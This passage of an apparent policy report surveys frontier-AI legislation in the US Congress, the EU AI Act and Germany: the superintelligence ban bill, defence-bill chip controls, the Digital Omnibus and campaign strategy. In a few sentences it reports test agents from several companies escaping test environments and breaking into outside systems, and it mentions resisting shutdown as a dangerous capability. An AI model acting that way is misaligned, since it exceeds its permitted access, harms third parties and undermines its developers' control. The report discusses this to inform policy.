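It is hard to judge how much preemption to accept in return for a federal law. LawAI advised Congress not to pass the June draft, but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act partly made both changes. ARI's objections suggest further terms, such as an expiry date, or a delay so that each state duty ends only when its federal replacement begins.

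A floor is safer for campaigners but less attractive to companies, which would still have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones. Lieu would reject a ceiling and is drafting a bill that sets a floor. Democrats may be able to pass such a bill in the new House, but they will have fewer than 60 senators and will need the signature of a president who wants light rules. They may have to offer at least a partial ceiling again.

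None of the speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session.

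## The US Congress: proposed bans, the defence bill and elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but most of their bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Donald Trump's signature. Pending AI proposals range from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills in January.

### A bill's route through Congress

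After a bill is introduced, it goes to the committee that deals with its subject, or to several if it covers more than one. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings or call a vote, and most bills get no further. One example is a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing. It also has Democratic support, but LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows that it had not reached the Senate floor by June 2026, nine months after it went to the Commerce Committee.

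In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what happens next. Their allies on the Rules Committee decide how long members debate a bill and which amendments they may offer. Members can skip this step if two-thirds of those voting agree. They can also force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a "discharge petition", though majority-party members who sign one defy their leaders.

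In the Senate, by contrast, opponents of a bill can keep the debate open indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. The bill's supporters may have to win that vote twice, once to start work on the bill and once to finish. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of supplying power to data centres. That bill appealed to both parties, and it has little to do with the safety of AI models.

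Both houses must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress adjourns during that period, in which case it fails. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

### How many Republicans the Democrats need

Lau and colleagues counted 56 Democrats among the 100 senators on 1 December, including independents who sit with them, and at least 259 among the 435 House members. Republicans had 173 House seats, and the count omitted three seats. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes with the party.

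| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three missing seats, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 31, which is still about one in six. They would need one in four Senate Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber in which to overcome a veto as well as a filibuster.

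A moderate AI bill could realistically win the support of four Republican senators, since Hawley and others have already sponsored some. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule, because a simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules. But this would gain them little on AI before January 2029, because Trump can veto bills until then.

### What the superintelligence ban would do

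Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee.

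The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The pause would generally apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so the pause would cover several times as many models as those laws do. A new secretary of AI would adjust the threshold every year.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy one that was not already released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but the ban on modifying them, read literally, would stop developers from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw. It would also fit badly with another part of the bill, which would have the government supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

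The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. This could take a long time because the department would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it mostly took over existing agencies. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

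The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors seem to have narrowed between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have outlawed models already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the summary came out, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

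The later wording appears in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's copy of the sponsors' press release. It covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. To apply the first test, someone would still have to decide which domains count and how to compare people with machines in each. The second test avoids that problem, much as the definition in Alex Sobel's British bill does, but nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government.

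Crowell & Moring describe the definition differently, listing more specific abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. These are probably the dangerous capabilities that the bill restricts in addition to superintelligence. If so, this part of the bill would affect companies soonest, because some current models can already do the first two.

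A person who recklessly broke certain of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. A prosecutor might hesitate to ask a court to dissolve Google, so the threat of prison for individuals may be a more credible deterrent.

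### The arguments over the ban

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. Their main examples come from the summer of 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face and got into four other online services, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breakout. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from outside test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access.

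The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, along with similar statements from OpenAI and Meta. But the companies promised to stop under particular conditions, while the bill would stop everyone at once, whether or not a company's safeguards were adequate.

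Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. These statements show that knowledgeable people hold this view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

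Opponents most often argue that if American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Sanders replies that avoiding the most dangerous AI will take an agreement with China, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make such agreements official American policy and use export controls to slow other countries down.

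The comparison with Reagan gives Sanders limited support. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years to negotiate the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, and neither disarmed first. The bill's pause would start immediately, however long the talks took. Tying the length of the pause to China's conduct would answer much of this objection, but it would let Beijing decide when American companies could resume work.

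A pause would also make American hospitals, researchers and security teams wait for better models, while attackers could keep improving their methods with models from elsewhere. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think everything could be lost without a pause. How people weigh these risks depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and the bill's supporters and opponents are far apart on that.

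The bill almost certainly cannot become law in the next Congress, because Democrats are divided over how far to go and Trump would surely veto it. Its sponsors still want their party to prioritise it. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce it, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda on the first day.

Other Democrats are working on related proposals. Ro Khanna of California, who co-sponsored the ban, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a technical means of shutting down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A similar requirement was among the most disputed parts of California's SB 1047 two years earlier, though a kill switch sounds moderate compared with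 a ban on superintelligence.

### The case for voluntary measures

The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, though it also contains measures against national security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is probably referring to this order when it describes a June 2026 order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release.

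This approach has considerable advantages. A voluntary scheme can start at once, without a new department or an act of Congress. Officials can change their tests as models change, and companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them. Licensing would also give a few officials power over products that millions of people use. An administration could use that power to punish a company it disliked, which should worry Democrats as much as anyone while Trump is president.

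Companies also have reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products and knows more than they do about foreign spies. But any company can refuse, and the process applies only before release. Most of the summer's known incidents happened during model testing, so an official check shortly before release could have come too late to prevent them. The next president can also revoke the order.

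Trump himself mostly talks about growth. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was also proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so he may not have meant systems that surpass humans at most tasks, and the remark may not have been a direct rejection of the ban.

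### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, every year for more than six decades. Few members want to vote against soldiers' pay and military construction, so other proposals can pass as part of the bill. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text, usually late in the year, and each house then votes on the whole bill.

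A president can veto the defence bill, but risks being overridden. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only time Congress overrode Trump in his first term, which suggests that the defence bill is one of the few bills Congress could use to pass an AI rule over his objections.

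In late 2026 members of both parties tried to use the defence bill to tighten controls on exports of AI chips to China. A year earlier the administration had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Records published on 19 November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

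Lawmakers circulated language from four bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Lau and colleagues report that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would indefinitely ban companies from selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*, apparently an earlier version of the bill, required only a licence for such exports. Its co-sponsors came from both parties and included Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen. The Chip Security Act is meant to make it possible to check where exported chips are.

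The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, but on 3 December Congress was still weighing them. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, a report in The Washington Sun, indicates that members wanted the president's consent before acting. None of the four bills had become law.

Negotiators can drop a provision at this stage, as they did with the previous year's defence bill. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The negotiators left it out of the final text that December, along with the clause against state AI laws that Trump wanted. Opponents of regulation can therefore use the defence bill as easily as supporters can, but their provisions are just as likely to be dropped.

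Chip controls are binding, but they apply to exporters and do not require American developers to make their models safer. They suit a defence bill because they concern a military rival. An AI safety campaign would do best with provisions that have a similar justification, such as a duty to tell the government when a model breaks into a computer network or can help someone make a biological weapon. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to attach, since negotiators can drop anything that threatens the bill's passage.

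### Committees, the new caucus and briefings

Congress has no committee dedicated to AI, so AI bills go to various committees. The Sanders and Casar bill is before different kinds of committee in the House and Senate, the Senate's chip bill went to the Banking Committee, and the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The constitution does not mention committee chairs, but each can delay a bill and is therefore a potential veto player.

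A single AI committee might reduce this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position on the idea.

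The committee leaders have a self-interested motive but also a reasonable argument, since the members who understand export controls or medical devices already sit on the existing committees. A select panel might not simplify matters either, because the House usually lets such panels investigate but not send bills to the floor. A new one could add another set of hearings while the old committees kept their power to block bills.

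House members have set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and is led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system goes wrong, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. It is an informal group and cannot call witnesses or hold up bills, but it helps campaigners identify interested members of both parties, who can then lobby committee chairs.

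ControlAI, which briefs MPs in Westminster, has extended its briefings to congressional offices. A member of the House can employ 18 permanent staff, several times as many as an MP, and senators usually have more. Campaigners therefore often talk to a technology aide, who may know the subject well and hear from industry lobbyists every week. A free briefing adds less for these offices than it does for a British backbencher. But a persuaded member of Congress can do more than a persuaded MP, because American party leaders have less control over how members vote and any senator can obstruct business.

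There is no good evidence yet that the briefings have changed a bill. Sanders and Casar did not credit ControlAI in either of their announcements, whereas the British peers who opened the January debates thanked it in the chamber. ControlAI may still have influenced members or aides without leaving a public record.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's best-funded campaign group was Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour a single, light national standard. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates of both parties who want stronger safeguards. Both figures predate most of the campaign, so they show the imbalance at the start,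 not what the groups eventually spent.

The industry's groups spent more than the pro-safety groups, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the policy publication Transformer, found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But a group's record of wins is a crude measure of its influence. Groups often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, and in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, a group that backed more Democrats would look effective even if its advertisements changed no votes.

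Several candidates who had campaigned for strict AI rules won. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco, which Democrats were almost certain to win. Michigan is a better test because both parties can win there. Abdul El-Sayed, who has proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, won the state's Senate race. William Lawrence, who built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and called for a pause on AI development, won a House seat there.

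Evidence conflicts on how much AI influenced voters. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Both could be right. Asking people directly about a subject tends to exaggerate its importance, because they can call many things a major factor in the same vote. A voter who had always meant to support the Democrats could truthfully say AI mattered to them. The question also combined AI with data centres, and many people's worries about data centres have nothing to do with losing control of a model. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

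To find out whether AI decided votes, researchers would have to compare candidates who campaigned on it with similar candidates who did not. Until someone does this, the exit poll is decent evidence that voters care about AI in some form, but weak evidence that they want a law on frontier models. The poll may still influence Congress, since politicians act on what they believe moved voters. Potential presidential candidates were already publishing AI plans in September, before voting began.

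The elections may affect AI law sooner through the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If some of these states copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois, companies will have more reason to want a federal law, and Republican senators who listen to those companies may become easier to persuade.

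## The European Union and Germany: one law for many states

The European Union has had a binding law on frontier models since 2024, while the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break its rules on general-purpose models. A German campaigner can easily meet members of the German parliament, but those members no longer write the main rules.

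### How an EU regulation is made

In most areas, only the European Commission can propose EU laws. A proposal goes to the European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and to the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the text, and it becomes law only when they agree on the same wording. A few negotiators from each side usually settle the differences in trilogues, which are private meetings with the Commission.

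Parliament normally decides by a majority of votes cast. The Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Abstaining in the Council has the same effect as voting no, because it does not count towards the majority.

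A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without a vote in any national parliament. The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a new law, and the Commission may refuse, but must give reasons.

### How the model rules entered the AI Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It had no duties for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the act, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the act was still under negotiation. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a version that required developers of such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

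CSIS reports that negotiators for the EU's member governments were reluctant from the outset to impose duties on frontier developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg both lobbied against the rules for AI models, and one of Mistral's advisers was a former French digital minister.

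Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute pressed for binding duties. Supporters also argued that without duties for the developers of large models, smaller companies that build products on those models would be responsible for flaws they could neither see nor fix.

France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block the act, but they also needed a fourth government, even one as small as Malta's. The threat was serious enough to force a compromise, which negotiators reached on 8 December 2023. All general-purpose models would have light duties, and models with "systemic risk" would have heavier ones. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can try to show that a particular model is an exception. Developers could still use codes to comply,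 but the codes were backed by legal duties and fines.

The deal nearly failed in Berlin, where parties in the governing coalition disagreed over whether to accept it. KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, criticised parts of the text, especially its definition of AI. But it warned that failure might do more harm, because the coming European elections would leave companies uncertain about the rules for months. All 27 governments approved the act on 2 February 2024. Campaigners elsewhere might look for similar allies late in a negotiation, when companies that dislike a law may still prefer it to further delay.

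### The duties and the Code of Practice

| Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, from about 10^23 operations | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | All of the above, and evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against attack and theft |

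A developer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation of the American state laws.

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice that fills in the details of the act, and finished it in July 2025 after consulting companies and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSIS notes that the code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Developers complained that this went further than the act. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity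 breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it fulfils the same legal duties.

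### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office used its powers within weeks, though accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models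 after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

These were requests for information, and the AI Office has apparently not yet fined a model developer or ordered one to change a model. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He adds in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

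The AI Office is small for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that the office was hiring 38 more. The office also depends on companies to report incidents. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

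Campaigners have few formal ways to start a case. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously, but a campaign group can only write to the Commission. Several did so in a letter before August, asking it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

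The Commission also has reasons for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the developers with the heaviest duties under the AI Act are American, so any large fine for breaching it could become part of a trade dispute.

### The Digital Omnibus

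In November 2025, before most of the act's rules applied, the Commission proposed changes to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Germany and France wanted to delay the high-risk rules by 12 months, and American officials had criticised the EU's digital laws all year.

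The Commission gave more practical reasons. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were to supervise them. By March 2026 only 8 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. Governments had therefore helped cause the delay that they then gave as a reason for postponing the rules.

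The table shows the main changes in the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Original act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The act's own duties | Similar duties under machinery law, by August 2028 |
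| Staff's knowledge of AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Code of Practice | The Commission could make it generally valid across the EU | The Commission assesses it and publishes the result |

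Parliament and the Council took more than three years to agree on the AI Act but less than eight months to amend it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over product safety law held up the deal in April 2026, but the approaching deadline put everyone under pressure to finish. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

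Supporters of the Omnibus can fairly say that it postponed duties rather than repealing them, and that it would have been unjust to fine companies for failing to meet standards nobody had written. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the product and the model. The office can now inspect business premises in the EU and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

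But people who would have had new protections in August 2026 must wait at least 16 months longer. The companies and governments that asked for this delay may ask for another in 2027.

The model duties survived even though the companies' letter had asked to pause them too. They were probably easier to defend because they already applied, affected few companies and came with a finished code of practice that most leading developers had signed. The high-risk rules covered thousands of firms that had not yet started to comply. Supporters of a new law therefore have good reason to want early start dates and technical guidance that is ready in time.

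The Omnibus also shows that reopening a law can make it stricter. The ban on sexual images was not in the Commission's proposal, but legislators added it after a scandal in January 2026 over images made with Musk's chatbot Grok. Campaigners who want to ban other kinds of AI could use the next amending bill, much as Americans use the defence bill, though they would need similar public anger or an equally clear case.

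Some changes do not need a bill. The Commission can adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament can object only if 361 of its 720 members vote to do so, however many turn up. A campaign that watched only for new bills could miss a decision to exempt half the models the law now covers.

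### What Germany can still decide

EU law overrides German law where they conflict. The AI Act is largely what the American debate calls a ceiling, since it is meant to give companies one set of rules across the EU. If the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the German parliament, required extra safety tests for models sold in Germany, its law would almost certainly conflict with the act. Also, only the Commission can enforce the act's rules for models.

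The act leaves some room for national measures. It does not cover military uses or national security, and it mainly applies to models that developers put on the EU market. Germany could arguably ban training superintelligence on its territory, but developers train the leading models elsewhere. Germany can also fund its own experts, decide how its authorities use AI and set some liability rules.

The Greens, who are in opposition, tried to use this leeway in a motion first debated on 13 November 2026. They asked the government to strengthen the national cybersecurity agency, turn Germany's new AI safety institute into an independent testing body, and make AI companies and their executives liable for harm. They also wanted binding safety rules for self-improving systems and asked the government to examine how to shut such systems down in an emergency. The motion calls on the government to work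 for common standards and independent supervision at the European and international level (Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026)). It went to committee. Even if the Bundestag passed it, it would be a political request and not a law.

Germany's 16 states have less influence over frontier models than American states do. They may legislate on economic matters only where the federation has not done so, and EU law on these models takes precedence over both state and federal law. The states control much of the planning process for data centres, and they run schools and the police, which use AI. Their governments also sit in the Bundesrat, which must consent to some federal laws, including many that tell state authorities how to carry them out. The Bundesrat could therefore delay parts of Germany's arrangements for supervising AI, but not the duties that EU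 law places on OpenAI or Google.

The federal government's vote in the Council matters far more. Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, over half the population share a blocking minority needs. German ministers usually abstain when the coalition parties cannot agree, and an abstention counts as a vote against, so a junior coalition partner can deprive a law of the support of the EU's largest member state. In Tsebelis's terms, a partisan veto player in one country gains part of a veto over the whole EU.

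The Bundestag can try to influence that vote. Under the German constitution, the government must inform it early about EU proposals and take its opinion into account in negotiations, though the government can depart from that opinion for important reasons. The Bundesrat has similar rights, but its opinion carries less weight on AI models than on subjects that mainly belong to the states, such as education and broadcasting.

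### The campaign in Germany

ControlAI entered its German project in the Bundestag's lobby register in January 2026. The entry, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), lists the project's aims as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI and does not mention a ban. The group uses the same one-to-one briefings as in Britain. By March it had briefed 100 or more lawmakers in Germany and Canada, but Andrea Miotti does not say how many were German.

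The German campaign was still rudimentary in April. ControlAI's page for Germany named one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The statement beside his name called for Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, and the page invited members of the House of Lords to sign. If half of the 100 lawmakers briefed were German, about one in 50 of the Germans had signed publicly, compared with roughly half of those briefed in Britain. This comparison is rough because the page may have been out of date.

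German lawmakers may also be harder to persuade. Fersen (2026) argues in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* that much of the German public sees talk of superintelligence as a sales pitch from Silicon Valley. ControlAI's usual opening, a list of company heads who have warned of extinction, could strengthen that suspicion. More than half of Bundestag members hold their seats through party lists, so they may depend more on their party than British MPs do.

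A single British MP can introduce a bill, but in the Bundestag it takes a parliamentary group or 5% of the members, which is 32 people. Even if a campaign had signatures from 32 members, EU law would already cover most of what their bill on AI models could contain.

ControlAI's statement avoids this problem because it asks for an international agreement, which the German government is free to seek. Signatories from the governing parties are the most useful because they can raise the subject privately with ministers who need their votes. Mieves belongs to one of those parties, and a few dozen colleagues like him could press for a Bundestag opinion on the next EU proposal or persuade the government not to support a weaker AI Act.

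Some politicians already hold such views, and there is no sign that they got them from ControlAI. In a September 2026 debate, Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat who chairs the Bundestag's research committee, called for slower development of new models. Tobias Ebenberger of the far-right AfD said nobody could want a superintelligence that acted on its own (dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*). Konstantin von Notz, a leading Green, proposed a moratorium on new AI applications (*Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*). The summer's break-outs and the AI companies' own warnings probably did more to change the mood than any briefing.

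The German government has been more cautious. A spokesman said it took the warnings very seriously but preferred a solution among the G7 countries (Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026)). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger also wants international rules, and stresses that AI can secure Germany's prosperity (Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026)). The new safety institute still had no head in late September.

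PauseAI Germany, which is also in the lobby register, wants a treaty that bans superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. An international authority modelled on the nuclear watchdog IAEA would approve large training runs. About 90 people attended the group's rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy. The group has 15 local groups and says that 153 professors support an appeal for an AI safety agreement (PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026)). The professors' support probably helps it more than the rally, because a protest of 90 people is unlikely to put much pressure on a government.

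Industry agrees with campaigners on some points. Bitkom, the main association of German digital companies, considers it plausible that AI will match people at nearly all cognitive tasks between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. In *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), it asks the government to make preparing for this a national priority. This request falls well short of binding rules, but it means ministers can no longer dismiss the subject as something only activists care about.

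### A million signatures

The European Citizens' Initiative lets the public ask the Commission directly for a new law. Seven organisers living in seven member states must collect a million signatures within 12 months. They must also reach the national minimum in at least seven states. This minimum ranges from about 4,300 signatures in Malta to about 69,000 in Germany. If they succeed, Parliament holds a public hearing, and the Commission must meet the organisers and reply within six months, but it does not have to propose anything.

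The results have been modest. An initiative on the right to water collected more than 1.6 million signatures by 2013, and the EU adopted a new drinking water law that reflected some of its demands in 2020. After another initiative, against keeping farm animals in cages, the Commission promised legislation by the end of 2023 but did not keep its promise. Both initiatives concerned issues that people already understood and cared about.

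An AI safety initiative would need about 2,700 signatures a day for a year to reach a million, which is about 30 times the number of people who had written to lawmakers through ControlAI's website by January 2026. A public failure could also hurt the campaign, because opponents would cite it as evidence that few Europeans cared.

An initiative might still suit a movement that is already large. It would give volunteers in many countries the same task, and a hearing would bring the subject before members of Parliament from all of them. Organizers could probably also use it to ask the Commission to seek a treaty, since the EU's General Court ruled in 2017 that initiatives may concern international negotiations. For a small group, getting a law by amending a bill already before Parliament takes far fewer resources.

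### Burden or model for others?

Critics of the EU's rules argue that Europe is regulating an industry it barely has. American and Chinese companies lead in frontier models, and a European challenger must spend money on compliance that its rivals spent on growth when they were its size. In the Omnibus, the EU itself concedes that the act was more burdensome than expected. Users may also lose out if the act is part of the reason companies delay or withhold some models in the EU.

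This argument is much stronger for the high-risk rules than for the model duties. High-risk rules affect European manufacturers, hospitals and employers, many of them small. The heaviest model duties affect only developers with the money to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and they apply to any such developer that sells in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Mistral, which fought the model rules in 2023, later signed the code.

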